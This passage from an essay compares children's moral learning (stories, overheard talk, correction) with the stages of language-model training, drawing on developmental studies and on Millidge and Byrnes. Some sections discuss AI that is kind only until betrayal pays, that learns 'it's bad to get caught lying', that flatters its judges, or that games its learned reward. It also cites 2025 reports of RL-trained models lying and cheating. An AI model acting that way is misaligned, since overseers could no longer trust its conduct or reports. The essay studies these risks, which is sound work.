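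Asking children to explain a story seems to help them understand its moral. Caren Walker and Tania Lombrozo tested this in two experiments with five- and six-year-olds, published in 2017. Children they prompted to explain parts of a story were better than a comparison group at finding its moral and applying it to a new situation. In some cases this worked better than telling them the moral outright. The improvement was in the children's understanding, however, and the experiments on honesty show that understanding doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

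Reading a book to a child can involve much more than exposing them to a text. A parent who stops to ask why the fox has no friends left is drawing the child's attention to the part that matters, and will probably respond to the child's answer. That response is direct feedback on the child's interpretation, even if the child hasn't done anything right or wrong.

### Stories about the child

The honesty experiments all measured the effect of a single reading on a single answer a few minutes later. A child who hears one story a night between their second and seventh birthdays will hear about 1,800. The children in the comparison groups had grown up with stories too, so the experiments could estimate only what one more story added. One more story might add little even if the earlier stories had taught the children a great deal, and the experiments can't show whether they had.

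Families also tell stories about their own children, who may hear the same one many times. Peggy Miller, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and her colleagues recorded everyday life in six families in Taipei and six in Chicago. Their 1997 article, *Personal Storytelling as a Medium of Socialization in Chinese and American Families*, analyses more than 200 stories about things that had happened to the families' two-and-a-half-year-olds. The Taipei families were more likely to use these stories to teach. They would retell a child's misdeed in front of the child, make clear which rule it broke, and sometimes end by saying how to behave. The Chicago families mostly told stories to amuse people and present the child favourably, and they tended to leave out misdeeds or treat them as funny.

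If the girl who grabbed the toy truck were from one of the Taipei families, her parents might tell her grandmother about it in front of her that evening, and ask the girl what she should have done. A Chicago family might never mention it again, or might joke about how determined she is. The Taipei conversation gives the girl direct feedback several hours after the event. It also gives her brother, who is listening, another chance to learn from something he didn't do.

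Miller and her colleagues studied how only twelve families talk, and didn't test whether the stories made the children in Taipei behave any better. But they recorded moral stories in ordinary life, where adults repeat them, argue about them and base them on people the child knows. These stories also avoid the problem with the beavers, because a child doesn't need to work out how a story about a recent incident with a truck applies to other trucks.

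## Which part of childhood corresponds to pretraining?

Family conversations like those in Taipei mix correction with storytelling. Language model developers mostly keep these kinds of input separate and use them in a fixed order. We can therefore sort a child's experiences by the training stage each resembles, and then ask how much of each kind a child gets.

| In a childhood | In training | What the learner receives |
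|---|---|---|
| Other people's conduct, overheard talk, stories | Pretraining | Material that others produced, with no verdict on the learner |
| Demonstrations staged for the child | Example conversations | An example that somebody chose for the learner to copy |
| Praise and correction | Preference fine-tuning | Somebody's judgement of what the learner did |
| Success and failure in the world | Reinforcement learning on tasks | A result that nobody has to judge |

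The scolding that the boy at the playgroup watched belongs in the top row, even though it was direct feedback for his sister. Novels, court reports and advice columns often describe an offence and what happened to the offender. A model can therefore learn what people punish during pretraining, before it gets any feedback on its own output.

A father who ties a shoelace slowly and says "like this" is doing roughly what developers do when they write an example conversation. Such demonstrations differ little from ordinary observation. Models learn from example conversations and ordinary text with the same kind of loss, and the three-year-olds corrected Max about as often whether or not the adult had addressed them. If there were only two categories, demonstrations would probably belong with observation. Picture books are also a borderline case, but when parents choose them for their lesson,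 they resemble midtraining more than pretraining, because they were selected for their effect on the learner.

Reinforcement learning on tasks has clear counterparts in childhood, such as when a child builds a tower of blocks badly and it falls over. There are fewer in moral learning, because telling a lie has no such physical result. Other children's reactions do provide some feedback of this kind. A girl who grabs every truck may find that nobody wants to play with her, even if nobody tells her why.

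People who say parents give their toddlers RLHF are thinking only of praise and correction, though they could be right that these matter most.

### Millidge's account of human values

In a 2023 essay on the computational anatomy of human values, Beren Millidge tries to explain how material from the top row could come to guide people's behaviour. Millidge's main proposal is that human values are mostly linguistic concepts, which people learn without supervision and which then become tied to behaviour. "Without supervision" here means that the learner gets no rewards or correct answers from a teacher and only has to predict its own input, as a model does in pretraining.

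On this account, most of the brain by volume predicts upcoming sensory input, and the language regions predict speech and writing. To predict talk well, a child needs concepts such as "fair", "spoilt" and "cruel", because people use them all the time, often to judge each other. Concepts that appear in similar contexts are placed close together in the child's internal map of meanings, much as they are in a language model. A child at this point could say which acts people call cruel without being bothered by cruelty.

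Another system, which learns from reward, attaches good or bad feelings to places on the map. Words like "good" and "right" already have pleasant associations, and people tend to reward a child for showing values they approve of. The feelings then spread to nearby concepts. Millidge uses this to explain why people who share one opinion with a political party often adopt others that don't follow from it, and why propagandists keep repeating a name next to words the audience already likes.

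Values then affect behaviour in two ways. First, when people are fed, warm and safe, strong rewards are rare, and they can decide what to do by asking what one *should* do in such a situation. They answer using predictions they learned from the surrounding culture. Second, reward trains habits of thought, so that people come to think along certain lines without asking the question.

In Millidge's account, then, people learn concepts and how they relate to each other through observation, and feedback through reward makes them care about some of these concepts. In a language model, pretraining would form the concept of cruelty and preference fine-tuning would turn the model against it. A small amount of feedback could then have a large effect, because it would only have to pick out concepts that already exist.

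Millidge warns that much of this is conjecture that goes well beyond the current science and is almost certainly wrong in many respects, and that the neurophysiology of values is highly contentious. Millidge is more confident about the broad division of labour between the brain's systems and the core claim that values are learned concepts.

The word "linguistic" is the part of the account that is hardest to reconcile with the research on children, since three-year-olds inferred rules from a stranger who explained nothing. The account could still hold if "linguistic" were changed to "learned by prediction". But a child would then seem less like a system that learns from text, because so much of what the child predicts is sights, faces and tones of voice.

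### The tokens in one training run

Companies seldom publish how much data they use in each stage of training, but Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several versions of a fairly small model, with 6.9 billion weights, to find out whether text about AI affects how a model behaves. They trained each version on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They then trained it on 2.15 million example conversations, about 4 billion tokens over two passes, and on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

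The ratio of the material before post-training to the example conversations is

550 billion ÷ 4 billion ≈ 138

The example conversations added less than 1% to the text the model had already been trained on. Tice and colleagues give the size of the preference stage in pairs, not tokens. If the average pair were 1,000 tokens long, which is only a guess, the stage would total 270 million tokens, and the earlier text would be about 2,000 times as large.

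Even those pairs weren't strictly direct feedback, because the model in training had written neither answer. The researchers used a method called delta learning, in which the better answer usually comes from a stronger model and the worse one from a weaker model. The model in training was more like a child who sees one classmate praised and another corrected than like the girl with the truck. The run also included no reinforcement learning on tasks, so this model seems to have become an assistant without anyone ever judging its own answers.

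Many commercial models also learn from judgements of their own answers, and the largest companies do a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks as well. Their ratios will differ, but these models also start by training on a very large body of text that contains no feedback on their own performance.

### The words in a childhood

Researchers estimate children's input by fitting them with small recorders and extrapolating. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate of about 13,000 words a day, which gives

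13,000 × 365 × 10 ≈ 47 million words by age ten

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year from the same recordings, or 20 to 70 million by age ten, including speech the child only overhears. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a wider range of 100,000 to a million words a month, which would be 12 to 120 million by age ten, not counting anything the child reads.

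Someone has to listen to the recordings to determine how much of this speech is addressed to the child. Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues (2024), in *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences*, did this for random clips from daylong recordings of 69 children under three, growing up with North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal, or Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* reports a similar count for Shipibo-Konibo children in Peru and compares it with earlier figures for two of the other groups. The table gives minutes of speech per hour.

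| Children | Addressed to the child | Addressed to others | Share not addressed to the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five groups in Bunce and colleagues | 3.66 | 10.08 (adults only) | 73% |
| Shipibo-Konibo | 3.9 | 16.3 | 81% |
| Tseltal, earlier study | 3.63 | 21.05 | 85% |
| Yélî Dnye, earlier study | 3.13 | 35.9 | 92% |

If the lowest of these shares held throughout childhood, about 35 million of the 47 million words would be talk between other people. That assumption is doubtful, because none of the children that Bunce and colleagues studied was older than three, and the amount of adult conversation they heard seemed to fall as they grew, perhaps because children who can walk can move away from it. School changes the mix again, since a teacher who speaks to the whole class is addressing a particular child and perhaps 25 others at once.

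Most of what people say *to* a child isn't feedback either. They ask whether the child wants juice, or point out a dog. Suppose a child gets 20 remarks a day about its own behaviour, praise included, and each is ten words long. That makes 200 words a day, or about 1.5% of what the child hears. The figure of 20 is invented, and the real number would vary greatly between families and ages. But even 100 such remarks a day would make up less than a tenth of the words the child hears.

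This supports the first step of the argument from childhood to pretraining, that direct moral feedback is comparatively scarce. But the count covers only words, so it underestimates both feedback, such as a parent's disapproving frown, and observation, such as watching somebody share a biscuit in silence.

### How the counts mislead

The two ratios are hard to compare because their scales differ so much. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so the 550 billion tokens come to roughly 410 billion words. A child who heard 13,000 words a day would need about 87,000 years to hear that many. The example conversations used in post-training are a tiny fraction of the model's training data, but they contain about 60 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard in total.

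Most of the text a model learns from, like most of what a child hears, has nothing to do with right and wrong, so the amount of text doesn't show that a model has had thousands of moral educations. The argument depends on the ratio of moral material in the earlier text to moral material in the example conversations, which could be far lower than 138 to 1. In the training run by Tice and colleagues, about 7% of the example conversations concerned safety, or some 280 million tokens if those conversations were of average length. If one token in a thousand of the earlier text bore on how people should behave, that would be 550 million tokens, only about twice as many. If it were one in fifty, the ratio would be 39 to 1. The safety examples also mostly taught the model to refuse dangerous or abusive requests, which is a narrow part of morality.

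A small share of the input can still have a large effect. Tice and colleagues added documents that made up only about 1% of the text, and this changed how often their models chose the worse of two actions. So the amount of each kind of material is poor evidence of its influence, and a parent who says little may still be the person a child listens to most.

Overheard words might also affect children less than words addressed to them. Overheard insults about the invented Gearoos had a bit more than half the effect of insults said directly to the child. If that held generally, the talk around the children that Bunce and colleagues recorded would still have about 1.4 times the total effect of the talk addressed to them, instead of nearly 3 times. But one experiment on prejudice is weak evidence for how overheard speech affects children in general.

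A further problem is that children make better use of words as they get older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. In Frank's model of the data, the odds that a child says a particular word grow with age t in proportion to

t^κ

If κ were 1, each month of listening would add as much as the one before. Estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 10.6, a child who goes from 20 to 22 months has 10% more experience but nearly three times the odds of saying the word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler can learn "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. When Frank trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, their κ stayed around 1.

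Children may speed up because their memory and processing improve, and because they can use the language they already know to work out the rest. Frank points out that the evidence comes from fitting a statistical model, so it can't establish the cause. Nobody has shown that children's learning of norms speeds up in the same way. It would make sense if it did, since a nine-year-old who overhears a quarrel about money already knows what a promise is. If so, the later years of childhood would contribute much more to learning norms than their share of the words a child hears would suggest.

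People also hear language in a rich context, while a model gets only the text. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns against equating a model's tokens with a person's for this reason. A child learns more from "Give it back" if the child can see the truck and the father's face. But text has an advantage too, because writers often spell out motives and reasons that a child in the room would have to guess.

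### An older dispute about missing evidence

Linguists and psychologists have long argued about a similar count. In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon examined recordings of three American children and their mothers. They found that the mothers' approval depended mainly on whether a child's statement was true, and hardly on its grammar. One mother answered "That's right" when her child said of her, "He a girl." Brown and Hanlon noted that it was odd that this upbringing usually produces adults who speak grammatically but aren't especially truthful.

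Their finding lent support to Noam Chomsky's view that children are born with knowledge of how languages work, because without corrections, children seemed to have much less evidence to learn from than people had supposed. According to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, if children follow a rule by a certain age but haven't met enough evidence to choose it over its rivals by general learning, something inborn must have narrowed the choice.

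The philosopher Susan Dwyer made the corresponding argument about morality in 1999, which Prinz describes and rejects in *Is Morality Innate?*. Between the ages of two and three, children begin to treat moral rules, such as the one against hitting, differently from conventions, such as the one against wearing pyjamas to school. Parents don't explain this distinction, and they punish breaches of both kinds of rule. Parenting styles also vary widely, yet children everywhere seem to make the distinction. Dwyer concluded that the capacity for it is innate.

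John Mikhail, a legal scholar, relied on more intricate judgements. Most people think it is permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to stop it by pushing a man into its path. To judge the cases this way, people apparently have to distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Few parents teach this distinction, and most adults who make it can't state it.

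Three philosophers who doubt these arguments look for the missing evidence in different places. Prinz points to the way parents all over the world punish bad behaviour, which leads children to associate the behaviour with unpleasant feelings. On his view, moral rules are rules backed by emotions such as guilt and anger, so a child with enough of this training has the beginnings of a morality without any special faculty for it. Research by Judith Smetana and other psychologists helps with Dwyer's example. It found that mothers react differently when a toddler hurts someone and when a toddler makes a mess, so children may pick up the distinction from how their parents scold them, even though nobody explains it.

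Kim Sterelny, in *Moral nativism* (2010), accepts that people reliably develop a capacity for norms and that this capacity is probably an evolutionary adaptation. But Sterelny finds no version of the poverty of the stimulus argument persuasive for morality, and thinks adults support moral development by organizing the environment where children learn. A child whose family lets guests eat first can learn hospitality without being lectured about it.

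Shaun Nichols's later work on the size principle suggests that learners can also infer more from each example than Dwyer and Mikhail assumed. Nichols is harder to classify than the other two, because Prinz cites a 2005 paper of his in support of these doubts, while Heyes lists the same paper among defences of the nativist view.

These replies matter for the comparison with language models because people on both sides can overlook some of a child's evidence. If researchers count only lessons and corrections as evidence, almost everything a child knows about right and wrong will look innate. People who compare a childhood to RLHF and count only the corrections will credit feedback with whatever the child learned by watching. However, Prinz's reply depends on feedback, so it doesn't support the view that most moral learning comes from observation. The replies also show that children have more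 evidence than Dwyer allowed, but they don't show that this evidence is enough.

Stich, a philosopher, describes a middle position, developed with Chandra Sripada, in which people are born with a mechanism for acquiring norms but get the norms themselves from their surroundings. The mechanism identifies rules whose violation usually brings punishment, works out what they require, and stores them. A child with such a mechanism would learn a lot from watching a sister being scolded. A language model has no such mechanism built in, but its training text contains many examples of punishment from which it could learn to do something similar.

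### What models add to the dispute

Language models have changed the argument about grammar. They learn to write grammatical sentences in pretraining, although nobody corrects them and their designers don't build in any rules of grammar. So a general learner can learn grammar from text, provided there is enough of it.

It is less clear whether the amount of language a child hears would be enough. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tested models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children, near the low end of what American children hear by age three. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is" to the front. The models preferred rules based on simple word order, like moving whichever "is" comes first. Children between three and five make many mistakes with such questions but very rarely follow a rule of that kind.

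More text and better designs help. Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition in which researchers trained models on at most 100 million words. On its tests, the best entries outscored Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words. But most of the tests concerned language, and 100 million words is more than most estimates of what a child has heard by age ten. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) criticizes earlier research for either skipping the range from 10 to 50 million words or filling it with text for adults. Its training sets combine transcribed speech with simplified stories, which stand in for the books and programmes that children also take in.

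For morality, the nearest equivalent would be to train a model on only as much family talk as a child hears and test which norms it could state. A large commercial model can state a great many, but it was trained on thousands of times more words than a child has heard, including works of moral philosophy. Its success shows that people's norms can be learned from what people write, but not that a child could learn them from 47 million words, most of which aren't about morality.

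### Where the match is loose

Children are corrected while they are still learning by observation, whereas a model has usually finished its reading before anyone judges its answers. A toddler hears "no" long before understanding most of the conversation at dinner, and the corrections continue alongside the stories for years. A girl scolded at three for grabbing a truck may hear later stories about thieves with that in mind. It isn't obvious how much the order matters. Participants in the competition run by Warstadt and colleagues often tried arranging the text from easy to hard, and mostly gained little from it. But they were reordering one kind of material, and mixing observation with feedback from the start is a bigger change.

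Children also choose whom to watch and whom to admire. Millidge mentions this as a difference between people and language models, since people avoid some sources and weigh others by how close they feel to them. A model in pretraining learns from whatever document comes next. Its developers filter out some text and repeat other text, a little like parents who pick a neighbourhood and a school, though parents have less control over whom their child admires there.

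Finally, children act from the beginning. Heyes describes how a child might learn to bow to elders in a Hindu family. The child sees adults do it, guesses that one should bow to anyone bigger, and tries this on a large playmate. If the people watching look pleased, the guess seems right, and if they look puzzled or turn away, the child tries another. Within a minute, the child goes from observation to feedback and back, and chooses the experiment that produces the feedback. A model in pretraining can't try anything out, so it depends on the text to cover unclear cases.

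When a child acts among other people, they also act on her. Eventually someone will grab a truck from the girl who grabbed one, and having it happen to her may teach her more about grabbing than the scolding did. This experience doesn't fit any row of the table, because it is neither a judgment of what she did nor something she watches happen to someone else.

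## Does observation give a learner values, or only knowledge of values?

A child can learn a norm by watching and still not care about it. Ellie, for example, may have left the make-up alone only to avoid a scolding. If observation gives children only knowledge of norms, then something else makes them decent. Pretraining might then explain what a model knows about morality without explaining how it behaves.

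Steven Byrnes makes the most detailed case for this view in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). He studies how the brain learns, and he expects future AI to work in a similar way.

### Predicting an act and doing it

Pretraining might make "back" the most probable word after "her father made her give it". When the model is later given the same words, it uses those probabilities to pick its output, so it will probably write "back". It goes from predicting the word to producing it without any further step. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

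A boy who often hears his father say "give it back" will learn to expect the sounds, but to say the words himself, he has to send commands to his lips and larynx, and expecting to hear the words doesn't send those commands. Byrnes argues that people imitate each other because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward signals in the brain. This would explain why people imitate selectively. You become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

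In another example from Byrnes, you see a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. You learn that he wants something, that he gets an ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds his being there. If you like ice cream, you may now join the queue. But you have learned only facts, and they give you a reason to act because you already wanted ice cream. This is still true if you understand Ahmed's thoughts, since hunters also try to work out what an animal is thinking without adopting its goals.

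Most people would also react to Ahmed with a little "ought". They might feel sorry for him, or decide that the queue is for losers. Byrnes attributes such reactions to innate social drives. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* divides the brain into parts that learn during a person's life, such as the cortex, and parts whose workings the genes specify, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genetically specified parts contain the drives that make food rewarding and pain unpleasant, and Byrnes thinks compassion, spite and the sense of fairness also originate there.

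The drive that matters most for norms is what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* explains that when you and another person are paying attention to each other and they seem pleased, that feels good to you. The feeling then spreads to situations where you only imagine what they would think. On this account, people follow norms when nobody is watching, and take pride in it, because imagined approval is rewarding too. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day.

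An ordinary reward wouldn't have the same effect. Byrnes expects that if you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed your robot following a rule, the robot would come to want you to *notice* it following the rule.

The biology here is speculative. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that the groups of neurons in question are not yet known to science, as far as Byrnes is aware. But the general idea has independent support. Researchers at the Center for Evolutionary Psychology in Santa Barbara argue that pride evolved partly to motivate people to do things that make others value them. In Andrea Estrada's news article on their work, the psychologist Daniel Sznycer calls pride "an internal reward" for such acts.

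A reader of *Social drives 2* objected that a wish for approval explains why people follow norms but not why they enforce them, as the three-year-olds did when they corrected Max the puppet. Scolding a rule-breaker wins approval only if people already see it as a sign of respect for the rule. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for other reasons, such as missing out on pizza because a sister voted for sushi. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger at an act means disapproval of it, and showing anger can then impress someone who cares about the rule. That is a lot for a three-year-old to have learned, although a child might also enforce norms simply by copying adults who do.

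### What Byrnes expects of future AI

Byrnes's main concern is AI that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning and not from imitating people. Such a system could watch people being kind all day and learn exactly what kindness looks like and what it achieves. It would use this information for whatever its rewards had taught it to want. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that algorithms which search for the best way to reach a goal turn even harmless-sounding aims into ruthless ones. For example, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.)

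Byrnes is much less worried about the language models of 2025, and illustrates the reason with some admittedly made-up numbers. Before any training, a model might have a probability of 10^−50 of producing a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on people's preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning with automatic checks to 30%. If we count how often the probability doubles, we get

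pretraining: log₂(10^−3 ÷ 10^−50) ≈ 156 doublings

everything afterwards: log₂(0.3 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 8 doublings

By this count, pretraining supplies about 95% of the doublings, but the other eight can still turn a model that almost always fails into one that is often right. Fewer might be enough in moral matters, since getting a model to tell the truth nine times in ten instead of one takes just over three doublings. So pretraining could supply nearly all of a model's abilities while later feedback decided whether the model was honest.

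Byrnes also thinks that imitation gives language models a good start morally, because kind behaviour in human text is seldom the first step of a plot. Suppose that 60% of a base model's behaviour is kind and stays kind, 6% is kind until there is something to gain from betrayal, and the remaining 34% is rude or incoherent. (Byrnes draws this as a pie chart without figures.) Preference fine-tuning removes most of the 34%. The people judging the model's behaviour can't tell the two sorts of kindness apart, so the ratio between them stays at 10 to 1 and their shares rise to roughly 91% and 9%. Reinforcement learning on tasks then rewards whatever succeeds, and Byrnes expects this to increase the share of the treacherous sort. As partial evidence, Byrnes cites reports from heavy users in 2025 that models trained this way lied and cheated more than their predecessors.

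Byrnes thinks AI will have to choose its actions by their consequences to go far beyond what people already know, whether it is a language model with much more reinforcement learning or something new. A commenter on the 2026 post objected that a system built on imitation might keep human-like goals as it became better at pursuing them. Byrnes answered that the influence of pretraining would fade if the system went on learning by itself for long enough, because results would determine which new ideas it kept. This is plausible if nothing else determines which ideas it keeps, but a system's human-like goals would influence which results it counted as good. The commenter made a similar point about people, arguing that their social instincts let them pursue long-term aims without being ruthless.

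Byrnes doesn't claim to know how language models will turn out. They behave to some extent as if they had Approval Reward, because they learned from people who do, but pessimists think this behaviour is fake or will break down as models improve.

### Whom children copy

Children copy some people more than others, as we would expect if copying depends on wanting to. Maciej Chudek and colleagues reported in 2012 that the odds of three- and four-year-olds learning from an adult whom bystanders had watched for ten seconds were more than twice the odds of their learning from one the bystanders had ignored. If the bystanders had watched the adult using objects, the children copied how she used objects but not her taste in food.

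Familiarity also affects whom children believe. In an experiment by Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris, published in 2009, two teachers disagreed about the names and uses of unfamiliar objects, and children aged three to five tended to believe the one from their own preschool. Four- and five-year-olds trusted her less after she had called some ordinary objects by the wrong names, but this made little difference to the three-year-olds.

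These experiments are about objects, words and food. In 1973, Marian Radke Yarrow and colleagues studied something closer to morals. They gave nursery-school children a temporary caregiver who was either warm or aloof and who showed them how to help others in distress. Helpfulness towards real people increased most clearly among children who had a warm caregiver and had seen her help real people as well as toy figures.

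The preference for a warm caregiver fits Byrnes's account well. The preference for an accurate teacher fits it less clearly, because a child who only wanted correct information would choose her too. Selectiveness also doesn't prove that imitation requires a motive. A language model writes like a careful scientist in one context and like an angry commenter in another, without needing to admire either. But the text a model is given determines whom it imitates, whereas a child brings attachments that last from one situation to the next.

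Bandura's distinction between acquisition and performance also supports Byrnes. The children who saw the doll's attacker punished had learned his acts without wanting to copy them. It is less clear whether the research on generosity supports Byrnes. Children who had seen a generous adult were still giving more two months later, although they had to give up something of their own and nobody had promised them a reward. Byrnes could reply that they wanted the adult to think well of them. But a general wish for approval can explain both why children copy and why they don't, so it will be hard to refute with experiments on imitation alone.

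### People who know the norms and break them

Byrnes asks readers to imagine how a callous sociopath would see Ahmed, taking in the same facts without any of the "ought". If such people exist and grow up among the same examples as everyone else, observation alone can't produce values.

Psychologists who study them usually speak of psychopathy, a combination of shallow emotions, lack of remorse, manipulativeness and antisocial behaviour. They mostly measure it with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which relies on an interview and the person's records. (Byrnes's own use of "sociopath" is looser. In a comment marked as low-confidence, Byrnes applies it to people with unusually low physiological arousal, as distinct from those whose main problem is anger.)

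An influential early study suggested that psychopaths don't even know the norms properly. In 1995, James Blair asked ten psychopathic and ten other patients in British secure hospitals whether various acts would still be wrong if no rule forbade them. Most people say that hitting someone would still be wrong, but talking in class wouldn't. The psychopathic patients didn't make this distinction and said both would be wrong. This is surprising for people who supposedly lack a conscience, and one explanation is that they wanted to impress the staff.

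Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl dealt with this problem in 2012 by making 109 prisoners sort the acts into two kinds, so that condemning everything no longer worked. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, published two years earlier by Maaike Cima and colleagues, reported that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Jared Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement.

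So people with psychopathic traits seem to know most of what others know about right and wrong, as Byrnes's argument requires. The evidence that they don't care is less direct, since Cima and colleagues measured judgements, not motives. The checklist also counts antisocial behaviour towards the score, so high scorers partly by definition break norms they can state.

In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other men as they watched films of hands touching or hurting each other. Brain regions involved in a person's own touch and pain responded less in the offenders. When the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. The offenders may have been able to empathize but not inclined to do so spontaneously.

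Psychopathy shows that a person can know norms without reliably following them. It doesn't show that the cause is a missing innate social drive, because people who score high on measures of psychopathy also tend to be impulsive and to learn poorly from punishment. Either trait could stop them from acting on values they hold to some extent.

### Acting without a reward for it

In Millidge's *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), people learn moral concepts by prediction, and reward attaches feelings to some of them. Millidge agrees with Byrnes on much of this, but adds that asking what one should do can lead from observation to conduct while bypassing reward. Millidge compares this to prompting a generative model with a desired outcome. Millidge also calls copying what others do or approve of "behavioural cloning", which in AI means training a system to output whatever action a demonstrator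 took. A father who joins the back of a bakery queue is acting on a strong expectation about what people do in bakeries, and may not be seeking anybody's approval.

Millidge adds that learned ideas can change what a person finds rewarding. Someone who knows a snake is only a photograph can override their fear of it, and Millidge thinks the cortex can likewise generate rewards for complicated things that exist only as concepts. In this way, people could train themselves towards values they first learned as predictions.

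On Byrnes's view, the father stands at the back because jumping the queue would feel bad, even if he never thinks about it. Both accounts predict the same behaviour in the bakery, but they might differ over what happens when following a norm requires a sacrifice. Millidge concedes that social roles tend to collapse once they threaten basic needs, so values that depended only on such roles would fail when they mattered most. Millidge also leaves open whether any amount of reinforcement learning makes an agent care about a concept for its own sake.

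Another reply is to accept Byrnes's description of pretraining but draw the opposite conclusion. If a child needs a motive to copy what it sees and a model doesn't, then text shapes a model's conduct more directly than watching others shapes a child's. The comparison with observational learning would then understate how much pretraining matters for today's language models. Byrnes largely agrees, writing that human-like desires and habits "come along for the ride" when a model learns to imitate people.

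A model trained on human text picks up everybody's habits, including those of thieves and bullies. Whether it then "cares" about honesty depends partly on what one means by the word. In practice, developers need it to keep behaving honestly in unfamiliar situations, including those where lying would be advantageous and nobody would find out. Copying human text makes the model able to behave this way, but does not ensure that it will.

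### When the caregiver leaves

Children eventually follow norms even when no adult is nearby. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval help pass on norms by acting as reinforcement and punishment. But behavior that depends on reward should die out when the reward stops. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) built a small simulation of how such behavior might survive.

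Their learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. It loses 0.045 for each step forward, and a caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 for reaching a green square. If we ignore the small discount for delay, a trip of five steps earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175. Once the caregiver leaves, the same trip loses 0.225, so the learner does best by staying where it is. In the simulation, it soon stopped going to the green square.

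A second learner also trained an internal model of the caregiver's rewards. Its utility was

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e is what it gets from the environment (here, the cost of moving), R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is its own prediction of that reward. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 afterwards. This learner went on reaching the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. In another version, the caregiver rewarded it for moving a boulder out of somebody else's way, and it continued to help after the caregiver had left.

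This resembles Byrnes's imagined Zoe, whose approval still counts when she isn't there. Like Byrnes, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the learner values social rewards from the start. They show how a learner might keep caring about an outcome after the person who rewarded it is gone. But all their social feedback was direct, and they note that learning from observation might need an additional mechanism to infer what the reward would be. A brother who only watched his sister being praised would have to infer that the praise would apply to him too, and he would have to want it.

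### Do values generalize as far as abilities?

The dispute about caring bears on the earlier one about generalization. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge argues against the view Soares set out in *A central AI alignment problem*, that abilities generalize further than good values. Millidge relies mainly on the claim that judging is easier than acting. For instance, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The reward models used in preference fine-tuning can be very simple additions to a language model, which suggests that the language model already computes most of what is needed to tell good answers from bad ones. Judging also allows for caution, since a system can treat an outcome it is unsure about as bad, but being careful won't get a bridge built if the system is unsure how to build it.

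One experiment supports Millidge's claim that models learn about human values almost entirely as a by-product of pretraining. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) found that a language model's internal representations contained information about human wellbeing learned from text alone. Judgements based on these representations were about as accurate as those of BERT-large, an older model that got 74.6% right after training on a full dataset made for such judgements.

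Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulation offers some support for the claim about judging. They trained their learner on grids with one obstacle, then let it practise without the caregiver on grids with five. It did better than a learner that had stopped training, and not measurably worse than one that still received the caregiver's rewards. Its internal reward, the standard it had learned for what was good, carried over to the harder grids well enough to improve its navigation. But when they trained the internal reward on only a twelfth of the data, the learner went round in loops that earned it high internal reward, and as that reward rose, it reached the green square less often. Millidge acknowledges the danger that a system may exploit errors in its own learned standard, and admits to not fully understanding how to instil values in a system that learns partly by habit.

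The opposing argument is that almost any training task rewards ability, even a badly designed one. The world also exposes mistakes. A model that is wrong about the strength of steel will design a bridge that fails in simulation, and it can then find the error without anyone's help. Training rewards good values only if someone has arranged for it to and judges correctly. If the judges sometimes prefer flattery to honesty, a model may learn to please them, and no failure like the bridge's will expose the mistake. The model might notice that it flatters people, but whether it minds will depend on the values it already has.

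This argument is compatible with everything Millidge claims about knowledge, since a skilled flatterer may understand honesty perfectly well. The disagreement is over whether a system that has the concept of goodness will act on it when acting on something slightly different earns at least as much reward.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that training has to choose between two aims for a model, doing what is good and doing what the judges approve of:

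odds after training = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × r_n

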